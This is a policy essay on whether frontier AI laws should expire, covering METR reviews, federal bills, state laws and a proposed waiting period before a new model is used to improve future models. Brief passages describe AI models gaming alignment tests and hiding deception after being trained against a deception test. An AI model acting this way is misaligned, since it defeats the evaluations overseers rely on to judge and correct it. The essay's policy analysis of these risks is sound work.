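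Better access does not mean that legislators will see the evidence. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. Even if that is a good reason, a legislature voting on renewal would have to trust METR's conclusion or arrange to see the evidence in private.

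### The case for expiry, and the replies

The Cicero Institute's *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* (2024) argues for expiring rules because making agencies put old rules through the full regulatory process again removes obsolete ones and brings fresh scrutiny to the rest. The paper covers state regulation in general, but its argument seems to fit frontier AI well. Gersen's preference for temporary laws on newly recognised risks also supports this approach.

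Early AI rules rest on weak evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) states that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk even for the next few months. A model may score well on a company's alignment tests only because training taught it to game them. Regulators who wrote today's tests into law would probably choose some bad ones.

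But the same uncertainty makes it hard to decide which rules should lapse. If nobody can measure the risk confidently, an expiry date forces legislators to decide whether to renew a rule without the evidence that the date was meant to give them time to gather. Cotra proposes making the evidence public so that people can develop standards, which supports lasting transparency duties. Expiry makes more sense for a requirement to use a particular test that research may soon discredit.

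The second argument for expiry is that thresholds and tests go out of date. Anthropic revised two of its danger thresholds, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, between its February and August risk reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February report, notes that models had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests, meaning they scored too high for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company's best task-based tests were also saturated in August.

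A law that named those tests would need frequent changes, but it would not have to expire. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. A company can keep publishing its methods and results even after it replaces every test.

Established companies may also defend rules that suit them. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft federal bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and fears that passing it would forestall stronger regulation. If Congress passed such a bill with a five-year term, critics would get a second chance to strengthen it.

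The same expiry date would let a large developer try to end a strong law by persuading one chamber to do nothing. Letting a weak law expire helps only if the rules that then apply are at least as protective, for example because state laws take effect again. About six weeks after the draft leaked, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a stronger framework that would let the government block dangerous models. That answers part of Hashim's criticism, although an outline leaves out most of the wording that would determine how strong the law is.

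### When a lapse might happen

Forecasts of AI progress differ too much for a drafter to choose a safe expiry date. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median date of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, if nobody slows development. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz also discusses many sceptics.

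California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Had it been given a two-year term, it would expire in January 2028, around Jurkovic's date. A five-year term would run until January 2031, soon after Patel's. Even if these forecasts are all wrong, a drafter who sets a fixed end date is assuming that the rule will be unnecessary by then or that the legislature will renew it.

Renewal could easily come late. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes political institutions as very slow. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Those were new bills, and an approaching expiry date would create more urgency, but Congress still let Section 702 and the cybersecurity law lapse.

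### The bills and state laws of late 2026

By early December, there were three serious federal proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. It mentions no expiry date or general review clause in any of them, though such a short comparison could easily have left one out.

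| Proposal | Main approach | What a drafter could add |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Outside evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | A date for deciding whether binding standards are needed |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a developer may release an advanced model | A review of wrong approvals as well as delays |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | A regular fresh decision on each growth limit |

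*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the original July version of the FRONTIER Act, which scaled duties to the developer's size and set uniform national standards. Scaling duties by size is a sensible way to limit the burden on small firms, but a small firm can also build a dangerous model.

Hashim and colleagues consider the start date the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would begin only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. If the law expired two years after enactment, they would be in force for only six months.

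Existing state laws provide more for checking companies than for reconsidering the rules. SB 53's core duties have no end date, though the state's technology department must recommend updates to its definitions every year. New York's law creates an office in the state's financial regulator to assess large developers and publish annual reports. Illinois requires independent audits. An audit can show that a company followed its safety plan, but it doesn't oblige legislators to reconsider whether the law requires the right kind of plan.

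These arrangements fit the risks better than automatic expiry would, but they leave a gap. A state could close it by requiring an independent evaluation every few years and a vote on whether to keep, change or repeal the duties. The duties would continue if the vote failed.

### Amodei's waiting period

A short restraint on developers is easier to justify as a temporary measure than a short exemption. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for frontier AI legislation that include a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main provision, under which a developer that trains a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait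 substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). If the wait proves needless, it will have delayed the developer's use of the model by some weeks. The harm from that delay is limited and mostly reversible, although competitors that don't wait may gain an advantage.

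The weakness of a temporary wait is that it ends whether or not anyone has found the model safe, and the developer can then go ahead unless the agency extends it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes using the wait as a minimum testing period. It would start at ten days and possibly rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving long tasks or many models working together, take longer to surface. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor to prove when the period began.

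Two analyses estimate how much time such waits would buy:

| Wait for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

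Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the delay is modest because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They used a forecasting model from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so their analysis and Lifland's don't independently confirm each other. Lifland's figures are also medians of wide ranges.

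Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Gould and Bostock's results, lengthening the wait from 14 to 60 days adds about 1.9 days of delay for each extra day of waiting. If that rate continued, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months for each model. This rough extrapolation suggests that 60 days is far too short for Amodei's goal.

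In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's 14-day commitment hopelessly inadequate. He assumes six more generations of models before a critical level of capability, and six 14-day waits add up to only 84 days. Lifland is more positive, partly because Anthropic would get practice at slowing down, but recommends a longer period.

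Christiano and Lifland both want a pause. Christiano would keep it until alignment and security are much better. Lifland would use it to seek an international agreement, because the United States is not far enough ahead of China to slow down alone for many years. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, citing AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. A pause that lasts until developers can show that their models are safe would suit irreversible risks better than a pause of fixed length. But somebody would have to judge whether the models were safe, and METR's reviews suggest that current methods could not support a confident judgment.

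### Different defaults for exemptions and safeguards

A frontier AI law can set different defaults for different provisions. Exemptions could expire unless renewed, while core safeguards continue unless the legislature ends them. The law would still require reviews of the safeguards. The table shows how such a law might work.

| Part of the law | If nobody acts | What must happen anyway |
|---|---|---|
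| Incident reporting and safety frameworks | The duties continue | An independent evaluation and a vote in each chamber every five years |
| Thresholds and required tests | The old versions continue | A published decision by the agency every year |
| Refusal to approve a model | The refusal continues | A fresh decision within 90 days if the developer submits new evidence |
| Waiver of a procedural rule | The waiver ends after 12 months | A public report before the developer can apply again |
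| Emergency use of a model during its waiting period | Permission ends after seven days | Published reasons once the emergency is over |
| Publication of the most dangerous models' weights | The weights stay private | A decision within six months of a complete application |

The emergency row adapts an idea from annawang, who would let an auditor release one named version early to deal with a specific incident. A standards or legislative body would then confirm or revoke the permission. The seven-day limit prevents a slow decision from turning an emergency exception into normal use.

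This design would handle many of the failures described in earlier sections fairly well. A dispute like the one over Section 702 could not end incident reporting, and a busy agency could not extend a waiver by ignoring it, as the SANDBOX Act would allow. Developers would also have to do the work of winning renewals, and they usually have more resources for it than public groups do.

The strongest objection is that the design entrenches mistaken safeguards. Suppose the law requires developers to train models until they pass a test for deception, and researchers later discover that this training teaches models to hide deception better. The requirement now makes models more dangerous, but it stays in force because it counts as a safeguard. Auditors who earn fees from the test may defend it, and so may large companies that have already paid to comply. An expiry date would at least end the requirement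 unless those groups won a renewal.

Compulsory votes resolve only part of this objection, since legislators may keep the rule by default. A better solution is to protect a safeguard's purpose but not its method. The duty to test for deception would continue, but the agency could suspend a harmful test within days and explain why. Developers and outside researchers should also be able to demand a decision on new evidence, and go to court if the agency ignores them. An agency under political pressure could misuse the power to suspend tests, so each suspension should end after a few months unless the agency replaces the test or proves it was harmful.

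Even then, it is hard to justify making the heaviest restrictions permanent by default. An unnecessary incident-reporting duty is a small burden on a large developer, but an unnecessary approval system could delay medical research or keep better security tools from people under attack. A five-year term for pre-release approval would be reasonable if incident reporting and the power to halt a dangerous model remained in force afterwards. Without that fallback, the approval system should continue until the legislature replaces it.
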